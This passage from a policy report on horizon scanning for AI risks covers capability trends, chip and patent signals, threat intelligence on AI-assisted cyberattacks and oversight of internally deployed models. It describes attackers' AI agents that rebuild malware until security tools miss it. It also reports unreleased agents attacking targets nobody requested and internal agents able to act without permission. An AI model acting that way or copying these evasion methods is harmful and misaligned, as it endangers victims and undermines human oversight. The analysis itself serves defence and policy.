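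Yet METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original median. The March revision looks like an overreaction to one noisy result, since the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. This is only one forecast, and METR had changed its tasks by November, but the long-run trend was fairly accurate and a modest adjustment for recent speed was more accurate.

For an agency, knowing when models will reach a given level of capability is often more useful than knowing how capable they will be on a given date. Suppose it wants a safeguard in place before models can do half of the tasks that take a person a working month, about 160 hours. If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach that level in just over nine months. If it doubles every five months, they will take nearly 13. After a year, the two forecasts differ by almost a factor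 of two in task length, but their deadlines for the safeguard are less than four months apart. If the safeguard takes a year to build, the agency should start now under either forecast.

If the work takes three months, the agency can wait, but waiting won't quickly show which curve is right. After four months the two curves predict 58 and 47 hours, a difference that noise could easily hide. The agency would do better to start the work when the measured horizon reaches a set level. A trigger at 80 hours leaves 3.6 months on the faster curve, minus the weeks needed for testing. A trigger at 60 hours leaves about five months, which is safer. Both triggers assume that growth won't suddenly speed up, which a curve fitted to past data can't rule out. It can't rule out a slowdown either, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential.

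### Chip sales

Chips limit how many models developers can train and how many copies can run at once. A hazard that needs thousands of AI agents working together therefore depends partly on chip supply. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold.

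Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted a 36-fold increase, but the actual increase was about sixfold, or 2.5 times a year. Cotra's forecast started from a trend that turned out slightly too slow, a much smaller error.

Epoch AI builds such estimates from chipmakers' financial documents. Reporting periods don't always match calendar quarters, so it assumes sales are spread evenly within each period. For one analysis running to the end of 2025, it also estimated part of the final quarter from recent growth. A new product can therefore start shipping before it appears in the data. For example, Nvidia had recently started shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Epoch AI says growth may have slowed further, though the evidence is not statistically significant and any slowdown could be a lull between chip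 generations.

Published growth rates can also differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI reports that total available capacity, which includes chips sold earlier, has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 boom. The 2.5 figure covers only new sales since 2024. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't establish that growth has slowed.

A world total also gives little information about who has the chips. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power is not in use at the top developers. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the global stock tripled in 2025. The location of the chips is also a poor guide to who uses them, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are available remotely, so a machine in one country may serve users in another. Regulators who want to know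 whether a risky developer is expanding need information about its contracts and power supply more than they need the world total.

### How patent scanning works

A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it, and often explains what it is for. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so a scanner searching in December 2026 mostly sees inventions filed by June 2025, several generations of AI models earlier. Some applications appear later or never, because US applicants who don't file abroad can ask to keep an application unpublished until the patent is granted, and governments can order secrecy for military inventions.

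The consumer agency worried about shopping agents could begin with classification codes, which patent examiners assign by subject. G06Q 30/06 covers buying and selling, G06Q 20 covers payments and G06N covers machine learning. Searching by code finds relevant patents whatever words the applicant used, but the codes are broad, and patent offices take time to create one for a new subject. The agency would therefore add a text search with terms such as "autonomous purchase" and "software agent", because "agent" alone would also return patents that mention estate agents or cleaning agents.

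Next the agency would group the results into patent families, the applications that protect one invention in different countries. Otherwise, a company that files for one invention in the US, Europe and Japan would look three times as inventive as one that files only at home. Family size is also useful, because filing in each extra country costs money and suggests that the applicant expects to sell there. The agency should date each family by its first filing, or an old invention will look new whenever another country publishes it.

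The last step is to check how quickly a patent family collects citations from later patents, since unusually fast growth may mark the start of an active field. Older patents have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so a fair comparison counts citations in, say, the first three years after publication and only among patents of the same year and subject. This adds three years to the 18 months before publication, so the method is useful for studying how a field grew but too slow to give much early warning about AI agents.

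There is some evidence that patents predict technical progress. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared patents in 28 technologies with how fast each technology's performance improved. A measure based on early citations had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of improvement, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation between technologies. However, the sample was mostly hardware, such as batteries and integrated circuits, whereas AI developers often keep a new method secret or post it as a paper. The study also did not test whether patents predict harm.

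Patent applications can become public too late or go unread. In July 2018 Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed an application for recognising pedestrians' attributes, including whether they were Uyghur. On the normal schedule it would have become public around January 2020, nine months after The New York Times reported that Chinese police were using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs. The press noticed it only in January 2021. The application was valuable as evidence of what a particular company had designed, but it gave no early warning.

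Microsoft filed a patent application in April 2017 for a chatbot that imitates a specific person, possibly a dead one. The application would normally have become public in October 2018, but it made headlines only in early 2021, after the patent had been granted. A Microsoft executive then said the company had no plans to build the product. People had been discussing such chatbots since at least 2016, when a Russian entrepreneur made one from a dead friend's messages.

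### Funding, job adverts and public purchases

Procurement provides the strongest case. In August 2016 police in Xinjiang, in western China, began posting procurement notices about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch brought it to wide attention 18 months later, in February 2018. Job adverts were also an early sign, because they revealed that the state was hiring people to act on what such systems found. In 2017 the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted tens of thousands of security jobs that the region had advertised in about a year.

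Other surveillance purchases left far fewer public records. Clearview AI, whose app matches a photograph of a face against pictures from the web, became widely known through a New York Times report in January 2020. BuzzFeed News later identified more than 1,800 public agencies whose staff had used or tried it, many on free trials that need no contract notice. Subcontracting also hides suppliers. Google worked as a subcontractor on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, so a search of contract awards for Google's name would have missed its involvement.

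When procurement records become public depends on the buyer. A call for bids appears before the purchase, which gives a regulator a chance to ask questions. In the EU, buyers generally have 30 days to publish the result, while the main US contract database holds back defence awards for 90 days. Public debate about autonomous weapons began long before some of the largest purchases. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, and the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones and other systems, in August 2023. A scanner relying on that purchase for a first warning would have received it ten years after the campaign began.

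Venture funding was a better guide to how widely a product would spread than to what would go wrong. In March 2023 Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, raised $150 million. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old user who had killed himself sued the company. The funding was a sign, 19 months before the lawsuit, that far more people might soon use companion chatbots. Italy's data protection authority had already acted against another companion app, Replika, in February 2023, partly over risks to children. An official who read about both the funding and the Italian action would have known the likely problem and that it was about to get bigger.

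Some hazards begin with almost no funding. In March 2023 a single developer released Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model set its own subtasks and work through them. Within weeks someone gave a version of it the goal of destroying humanity. That version achieved nothing, but people were debating the dangers of autonomous agents months before investors put $12 million into the project that October. Data on funding, patents and job adverts would have come too late to give early warning, but someone monitoring code repositories could have found the program on the day it was released.

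Job adverts fall between these extremes. Our consumer agency might see a retailer advertise for someone to handle refunds on purchases made by AI agents, and infer that the retailer expects such purchases and disputes over them. As with forum posts, the agency should save a copy of each advert and count distinct jobs instead of postings. A rise in adverts that mention AI may mean only that employers have started adding the word to old job descriptions.

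### Whether activity points to harm

The main objection to all these figures is that they measure activity rather than harm. Expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the chance that a use causes harm and by the average damage. Sales, funding and hiring mostly reflect the number of uses. If use of shopping agents triples while better design cuts the chance of a costly mistake to a quarter, expected harm falls even though activity rises, provided the average damage stays the same. Capability tests give more information about what damage is possible, but little about whether anyone will cause it.

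Supporters reply that the data only need to show where to look. This is convincing when the data are specific. The Xinjiang notices identified a buyer, a place and a purpose, so a researcher knew what to investigate next. The Character.AI deal identified a product whose users a health ministry could have surveyed. Global chip supply and total investment in AI don't show where to look, and growth alone doesn't either, because almost everything in AI is growing.

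A team could test the reply on its own work. It would pick ten types of AI product with fast-growing activity and ten with slow growth but similar numbers of users, then give investigators the same number of hours on each without telling them which group it is in. If they confirm six serious problems in the first group and one in the second, growth is a useful guide, but if they find six and five, the team should choose its targets some other way. The cases above can't settle this because people remember them for the harm or controversy that followed, and tend to forget well-funded products that turned out to be harmless. Even a good result would not cover projects like Auto-GPT, which had too little activity beforehand to fall into either group.

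## Using threat intelligence to spot new misuse

Threat intelligence is collected and analysed evidence about who is attacking, how, and with what tools. Because it starts from actual misuse, it is firmer evidence of harm than patents, funding and chip sales, which show what people are building and buying. It usually gives less warning, because an attack has to happen before anyone can study it. It is still useful for horizon scanning because the first few cases of a new kind of misuse may appear months before it becomes common.

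Four terms recur in threat intelligence. An indicator is a trace that an attack leaves, such as an internet address or a file name. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to do at one stage of an attack, such as breaking in or stealing data, though people often also use the word for the method. Attribution is a judgement about who is responsible. A confidence level is a rating of how good the evidence for a judgement is.

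### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence teams set a question, collect evidence, link it to an actor, judge how sure they are, share the result and revise it when new evidence arrives. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar cycle for a developer, which can also act by banning accounts and improving its safeguards. That cycle starts with detection and has no step for setting a question, yet the question largely determines what a team learns. A team learns more by asking what share of attackers use its model inside networks they have already entered, which can change from one quarter to the next, than by asking whether anyone is misusing the model, since the answer is always yes.

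No team can collect threat intelligence by reading millions of conversations. In March 2025 Anthropic described using software that summarises large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns, along with classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful requests and check the model's replies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, labelled GTG-20006, that is a good example of linking activity to an actor. One operator spoke Russian. The targets included Ukrainian government bodies, European ministries and makers of drone parts, and the methods resembled those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Each clue is weak alone, because anyone can fake a language,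 many groups spy on Ukraine, and attackers copy each other's methods.

Skill used to be another clue, but AI has made it much less useful. Anthropic found a lone political activist, several criminals and a state spy each running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Two operators in another group, which targeted about 50 organisations, were undergraduates.

Threat assessments rate both likelihood and confidence, and readers often confuse the two. British agencies express likelihood on a standard yardstick, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent. That is the probability the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) when it calls AI "highly likely" to make hostile actors faster and more efficient. Confidence, usually rated low, moderate or high, reflects the quality of the evidence. An analyst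 with one unreliable informant might judge an attack highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement. Under US intelligence standards, analysts should not state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence.

Revising an assessment is easy to skip because nobody asks for it. The NCSC revises its assessments by replacing them entirely. One from May 2025 looked ahead to 2027, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* now extends the projections to 2028.

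### Why a change in tactics is the better sign

In December 2026 the FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to AI-assisted attacks (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI's warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), advises readers to treat the addresses as a record of past activity, because a cloud company may since have given one to a harmless customer. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) Attackers can also edit the labels their tools send out. The FBI's behavioural signs should stay useful for longer, such as very fast decisions, quick changes to requests that fail, and the use of passwords found moments earlier.

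An account with an AI company is also an unreliable sign of who is behind the activity. Anthropic reports that the political activist worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Addresses are near the bottom, tools are second from the top, and ways of working are at the top. AI may be making tools easier to change. The group GTG-20006 set up agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. If other groups copy this, recognising a particular piece of malware will stop working as a defence almost as quickly as blocking an address does.

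*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the best data on changing tactics. The researchers matched 13,873 actions from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques run by the non-profit MITRE. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to develop attack tools fell by 12 per cent and its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. Its use to search for accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9 per cent, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2 per cent. Attackers seemed to be moving from using AI to prepare for break-ins to using it during them, a shift that analysts could not have seen in any single account.

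Only 54 of the 832 used AI to move from machine to machine inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Some of the gap comes from the scoring method, which gives such activities the most weight.

But counting techniques can miss the most important change. The highest-scoring actor ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The actor used 30 techniques, no more than dozens of medium-risk actors did, but had an AI agent chain the steps together and make decisions along the way. ATT&CK had no entry for that, so a scanner who tracked only catalogued techniques would have missed it, just as a team with an outdated watch list misses new threats.

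### Who sees what

| Observer | Sees | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its own models | Other models, and much of what happens to the victim |
| Security firm | Its customers' networks and devices | The attacker's exchanges with a model |
| National agency | Reports from victims, and secret intelligence | Attacks that nobody notices or reports |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that attackers may use different AI models at different points. When they do, each developer sees only part of the activity, and that part may look harmless.

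Some misuse is visible only from the victim's side. In July 2025 Microsoft's incident responders found malware that used an OpenAI service only to pass messages to and from its controllers. The attacker never asked a model for anything, so a classifier looking for harmful requests could not have detected the misuse.

Observers can also confirm each other's findings. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), based partly on data from more than 625,000 customers, concludes that AI is speeding up familiar attacks and that evidence of entirely new types is limited. Sophos sells security products and would gain from a more alarming result, so this one is more credible. The NCSC reached much the same view from incident reports. Anthropic's cases mostly fit too, but one exception matters for early warning. The group with the two undergraduates ran AI agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in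 security products, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Victims of such flaws may not know for some time that they have anything to report.

### How the companies' reports compare

Anthropic published its latest report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks to biological misuse. For cyberattacks, Anthropic tries to judge "uplift", or how much more harm the attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, by looking at speed, scale and depth. Uplift is the right measure for horizon scanning, but estimating it requires guessing what the attacker would have managed alone.

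Anthropic states that it found no misuse of its strongest models, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. This could be because those models have stronger safeguards, because attackers chose cheaper models, or because the company failed to spot some misuse.

OpenAI publishes shorter reports on individual campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has separate headings for the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact. The section on non-AI activity is especially useful because it helps readers judge how much AI contributed. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October, covers a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". The Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they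 worked for. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was those employees' own research.

OpenAI rated the two operations 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and they were the first high-impact influence campaigns it had reported (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). The ratings cover the whole campaign, so a campaign can rate highly even if AI contributed little to it. They are therefore not comparable with Anthropic's judgements of uplift.

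Google and Microsoft can combine records from their AI services with evidence from victims, because Google owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, and Microsoft supplies much of the world's office software. Shaw (2026) reports in *Google Threat Intelligence Group flags 4 agentic threat tools* that Google's analysts and Mandiant warned in November 2026 about attack tools including ARTEX and PentAGI. A year earlier, Google had described PromptFlux, malware that used a language model to rewrite its own code, and said the malware was experimental and could not yet compromise a network.

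In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi, a method it named CaptiveCrunch. Two months later, Anthropic described the same method from the attackers' side, as part of GTG-20006's work with Claude. Together, the two reports connect the victims' experience to the AI workflow behind it better than either does alone.

### The autumn 2026 rise in AI-assisted attacks

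On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) gives the fullest account, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using ready-made frameworks, designed for authorised security testing, to direct AI models through the stages of a break-in. They combined these with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC had seen no new weaknesses, and thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. The activity was also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that stealthier frameworks could follow.

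ARTEX was the framework that attracted the most attention. In an alert of 13 November, reprinted in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that a developer had released it free in July and that attackers had been misusing it since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the data of about 67,000 people. On 5 December, the FBI warned of wider campaigns against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, that had begun by at least October. It did not name a culprit, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

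Several earlier publications had pointed to the rise. In May 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would enable more attackers to break into systems. In August Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported on the espionage campaign. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months". The FBI and the NCSC give start dates for the rise from August to October, so the table measures lead time to 1 September, and each figure could be a month out either way.

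| Warning | What it pointed to | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025 | More attackers able to break in | 16 months |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | A criminal using an AI agent against many victims | 12 months |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | An AI agent running most of an espionage campaign | Over 9 months |
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | More use of AI inside victims' networks | 3 months |
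| Five Eyes, June 2026 | Major change within months | 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Public frameworks spreading the method | None |
| FBI alert, November 2026 | ARTEX by name | 10 weeks late |

The early warnings were vague and the specific one came late, but this mattered less than it seems for most organisations. If ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, a company could have acted on the vague warning of May 2025 without hearing of ARTEX. The exact name helps teams trying to recognise an attack in progress, and ten weeks was a long time for them to wait for it.

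Someone could have found the name sooner, because ARTEX was public from July and between 1,500 and 2,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub within ten weeks. The NCSC's statement named only six frameworks, so checking each month which ones were growing fastest would have been a small job. An agency would then have known which tool to ask victims about, although popularity alone would not have shown misuse, because legitimate testers also use such tools.

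The agencies' own understanding also lagged behind events. At the start of November, the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements concern different measures and may both be right, but part of the forecast rise had probably already begun by the time of the warning.

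The lead times overstate how well the forecasters did, because it is easy to pick out the correct warnings afterwards. A fair test would include all the warnings the same organisations gave in 2025, including those about threats that never appeared.

### Weaknesses and possible remedies

Companies choose what to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any type of misuse is. Companies may also have a stake in what they report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, exposed accounts, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The finding may well be correct, but OpenAI needs those data centres, so outsiders should want confirmation from someone with less at stake. A partial remedy is for each developer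 to publish the same few counts every quarter, such as accounts banned by tactic, even when there is nothing notable to report.

Open-weight models create a larger gap, because developers have no logs of models that people run on their own computers. Researchers who examined attackers' copies of ARTEX found Chinese models most often, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which was cheap and showed no visible safeguards when attackers presented the work as security testing. A report on misuse of Claude or ChatGPT would therefore have missed much of the autumn rise. Where logs are missing, researchers can study the attackers' own systems instead. By early November they had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. This sample overrepresents careless attackers, but it includes users of open-weight models.

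Better detection can look like rising misuse. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year they studied, and they accept that improved detection may have contributed. The odds that an account was in this higher-risk group rose by a factor of about 2.6, from 33:67 to 56:44. If the real mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic's chance of catching higher-risk accounts, relative to lower-risk ones, would have had to improve by the same factor.

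That is a big improvement for six months, so some of the increase is probably real, but investigators may also have turned their attention to the worst cases. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to map, and a long session with an AI agent leaves more detail than a few questions do. Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a selected set of banned accounts cannot establish that. Developers could settle much of this by running the current detector over last year's logs and comparing the results with those from recent logs.

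The developer of ARTEX withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. Attackers also read the reports, so publishing a telltale label invites them to change it. But keeping the label secret means that a small hospital outside the sharing network never hears about it. The sensible compromise is to publish tactics widely, because attackers find them hard to change, and to pass short-lived indicators quickly to organisations that can use them straight away.

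Much of the infrastructure for sharing threat intelligence already exists. Many industries have information sharing and analysis centres, where competitors exchange warnings, and the Traffic Light Protocol labels each warning to show how widely recipients may share it. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement does little about the models most common in the ARTEX attacks, because their developer, DeepSeek, was not part of it.

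Common formats make shared reports easier to combine. STIX, a standard for exchanging threat data between computers, lets the sender attach a confidence score and an expiry date to an indicator. An expiry date would solve the problem of the FBI's reassigned addresses. ATT&CK provides common names for attack techniques, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add the behaviour of AI agents. Until MITRE adds it, two companies can describe the same agent-run attack in different words, which will prevent anyone from combining their counts.

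## Scanning for models used only inside their developers

Most of the evidence described so far concerns models that outsiders can use. Staff at the leading AI companies often work with a stronger model weeks or months before outsiders can. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Scanners can observe very little of it, even though the models involved may be the most capable in the world.

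### What release reveals

Once a company releases a model, users find problems that the company missed. They complain, post strange answers and sometimes sue, while researchers run experiments and journalists investigate failures. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. Outsiders therefore learn only what the company chooses to disclose, except through leaks and accidents, which a scanning team can't rely on.

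An internal model may also differ from the version the company later releases. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can change the company's code or start training runs. Outsiders who test the public version thoroughly still learn little about the damage an internal version could do. Meanwhile, the company may be using the internal version to build its next generation of models.

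Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic was worried enough about an early version to hold a 24-hour review of its behaviour before giving it to staff widely, which it had never done before. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. An accidental data leak had revealed the model in late March, according to *Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post for software developers.

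In Anthropic's tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A software company that had known this in February could have set aside staff for the many repairs to come.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to a small number of partners, mainly organisations that maintain important software, so most outsiders knew about the model but couldn't test it. Anthropic later released another model in two versions. The general version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, which went to trusted partners, lacks the relevant safeguards. A scanner should therefore record two delays for each model, one until outsiders know it exists and one until they can test it.

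### How much capability a delay hides

A scanner can convert a delay into a difference in capability. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, the current models can do tasks about 1.3 times as long as those an outsider six weeks behind sees. The table starts from the 27-hour tasks that public models reached in November 2026 and shows how long a task an internal model could do if it were further along the same curve.

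| Delay | Level outsiders see | Internal task length, 3.6-month doubling | Internal task length, five-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1/1.3 of current | 35 hours | 33 hours |
| Three months | 1/1.8 of current | 48 hours | 41 hours |
| Six months | 1/3.2 of current | 86 hours | 62 hours |

Mythos Preview allows a rough check of the table's estimates. While only Anthropic's staff could use it, outsiders could test Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR later put an early version of Mythos Preview at about 17 hours (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*). That is 1.4 times as long, close to the table's figure of 1.3 for six weeks. The match is partly luck, since METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

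The conversion also assumes that METR's tasks resemble the work that matters. Naam found that the length of the tasks AI could do in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the same delay may hide less progress on that kind of work.

### The dispute over the gap

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted to keep future models internal permanently. The sources are anonymous, "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

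Some published results support them, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. In October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unconfirmed. These results show that internal models can do remarkable work, but it is unclear how far ahead of public models they are, because nobody has reported testing public models on the same problems with the same time and computing power.

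In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's public and internal models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about five points on a capability index, ranging from 4.5 to 5.4 depending on the counting method.

Converting a gap from points to months requires a rate of progress. A five-point gap is four months at 15 points a year, but two months at 30. If progress speeds up, the gap can stay the same in points while shrinking in months, or stay the same in months while growing in points. People who disagree about whether the gap is growing may be measuring it in different units.

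The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to grow on both measures. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues first that when progress is faster, each month of delay hides more capability. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a three-month delay would hide as much as a six-month delay does now.

Patel also expects the delay to lengthen. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards, prepare its cloud partners, deal with lawyers and train the model in skills such as slide design that its own researchers don't need. All of this takes effort away from building a successor.

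A company can also benefit from keeping a model to itself. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it had brought some plans forward by six months. But a company that holds a model back may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Patel thinks this pressure to release will weaken because the leading company will care more about reaching superintelligence first than about sales in the meantime.

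That is a forecast about incentives, and one average over seven months at one company isn't enough to test it. A scanner can begin to test it by listing the dates when staff first used each model, which developers sometimes disclose, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. After about ten releases, the list would show whether the delay before release was getting longer, but it would omit any models that the companies never mention.

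### What governments can see

Five official channels could give governments some view of internal models. Almost none of what passes through them reaches the public.

| Channel | What it delivers | Who receives it | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The summaries |
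| New York's RAISE Act | Similar quarterly summaries | New York State | The summaries |
| EU Code of Practice | Reports on a model's risks and uses, including its use in AI development | The European Commission's AI Office | The full reports |
| Safety institute access | Hands-on testing, if the developer agrees | Government testers | Most of the results |
| US pre-release access | Voluntary access up to 30 days before release | The US government | The terms and results |

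The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that an internal model gets around human oversight. They must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, but the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so a model used only by staff doesn't require a report.

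The state therefore depends on the confidential summaries, which can arrive late. A six-week internal deployment would start and end between two quarterly filings a little over half the time. Developers can also propose a different "reasonable schedule". If a summary arrives three months after staff get a model, the table above implies that the company's best models can by then do tasks 1.8 times as long.

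No public record shows whether any developer has filed a summary. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for the reporting portal, explains how to submit one but lists no submissions. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents, but the law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries.

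The incident reports have gaps too. In 2026 a swarm of unreleased OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, with an exception for models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase catastrophic risk. This definition suits horizon scanning poorly, because a break-in that harms nobody is a warning that officials would want.

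New York's law, the RAISE Act, is similar. In a January 2026 comparison, Kwon and Casper note that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also makes developers register, so the state at least knows who should be reporting. In both states, developers can decide for themselves what counts as using a model "extensively", and neither law provides an independent way to verify the summaries. The RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so a lack of filings before then isn't evidence that developers had nothing to report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with such a law.

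*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, treats the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. It recommends stronger independent evaluation and fuller incident reporting, without which California may collect many documents without knowing whether to trust them.

The EU's rules require more detail but are tied more closely to a model's release. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must submit a model report describing how they have used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models, but that report is due when they place the model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper found that the main document is the company's general safety framework. Developers must report serious incidents at any stage.

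Testing by safety institutes gives officials their own evidence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The public mostly learns about such tests from the developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in its reports (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Governments also need the developer's cooperation. Bello thinks this puts Canada and the EU in a weak position, and she wants them to demand access together.

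US President Trump signed an order in June 2026 calling for the voluntary access listed in the table. If the government had received Mythos Preview 30 days before its announcement, it would have got the model on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff did. The 30 days would never begin for a model that a company never plans to release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

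### METR's pilot with four developers

An outside evaluator can see more than most of these channels provide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

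The pilot's timing suits horizon scanning because it doesn't depend on product releases. METR assessed companies instead of individual products and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, which included the day Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to its staff.

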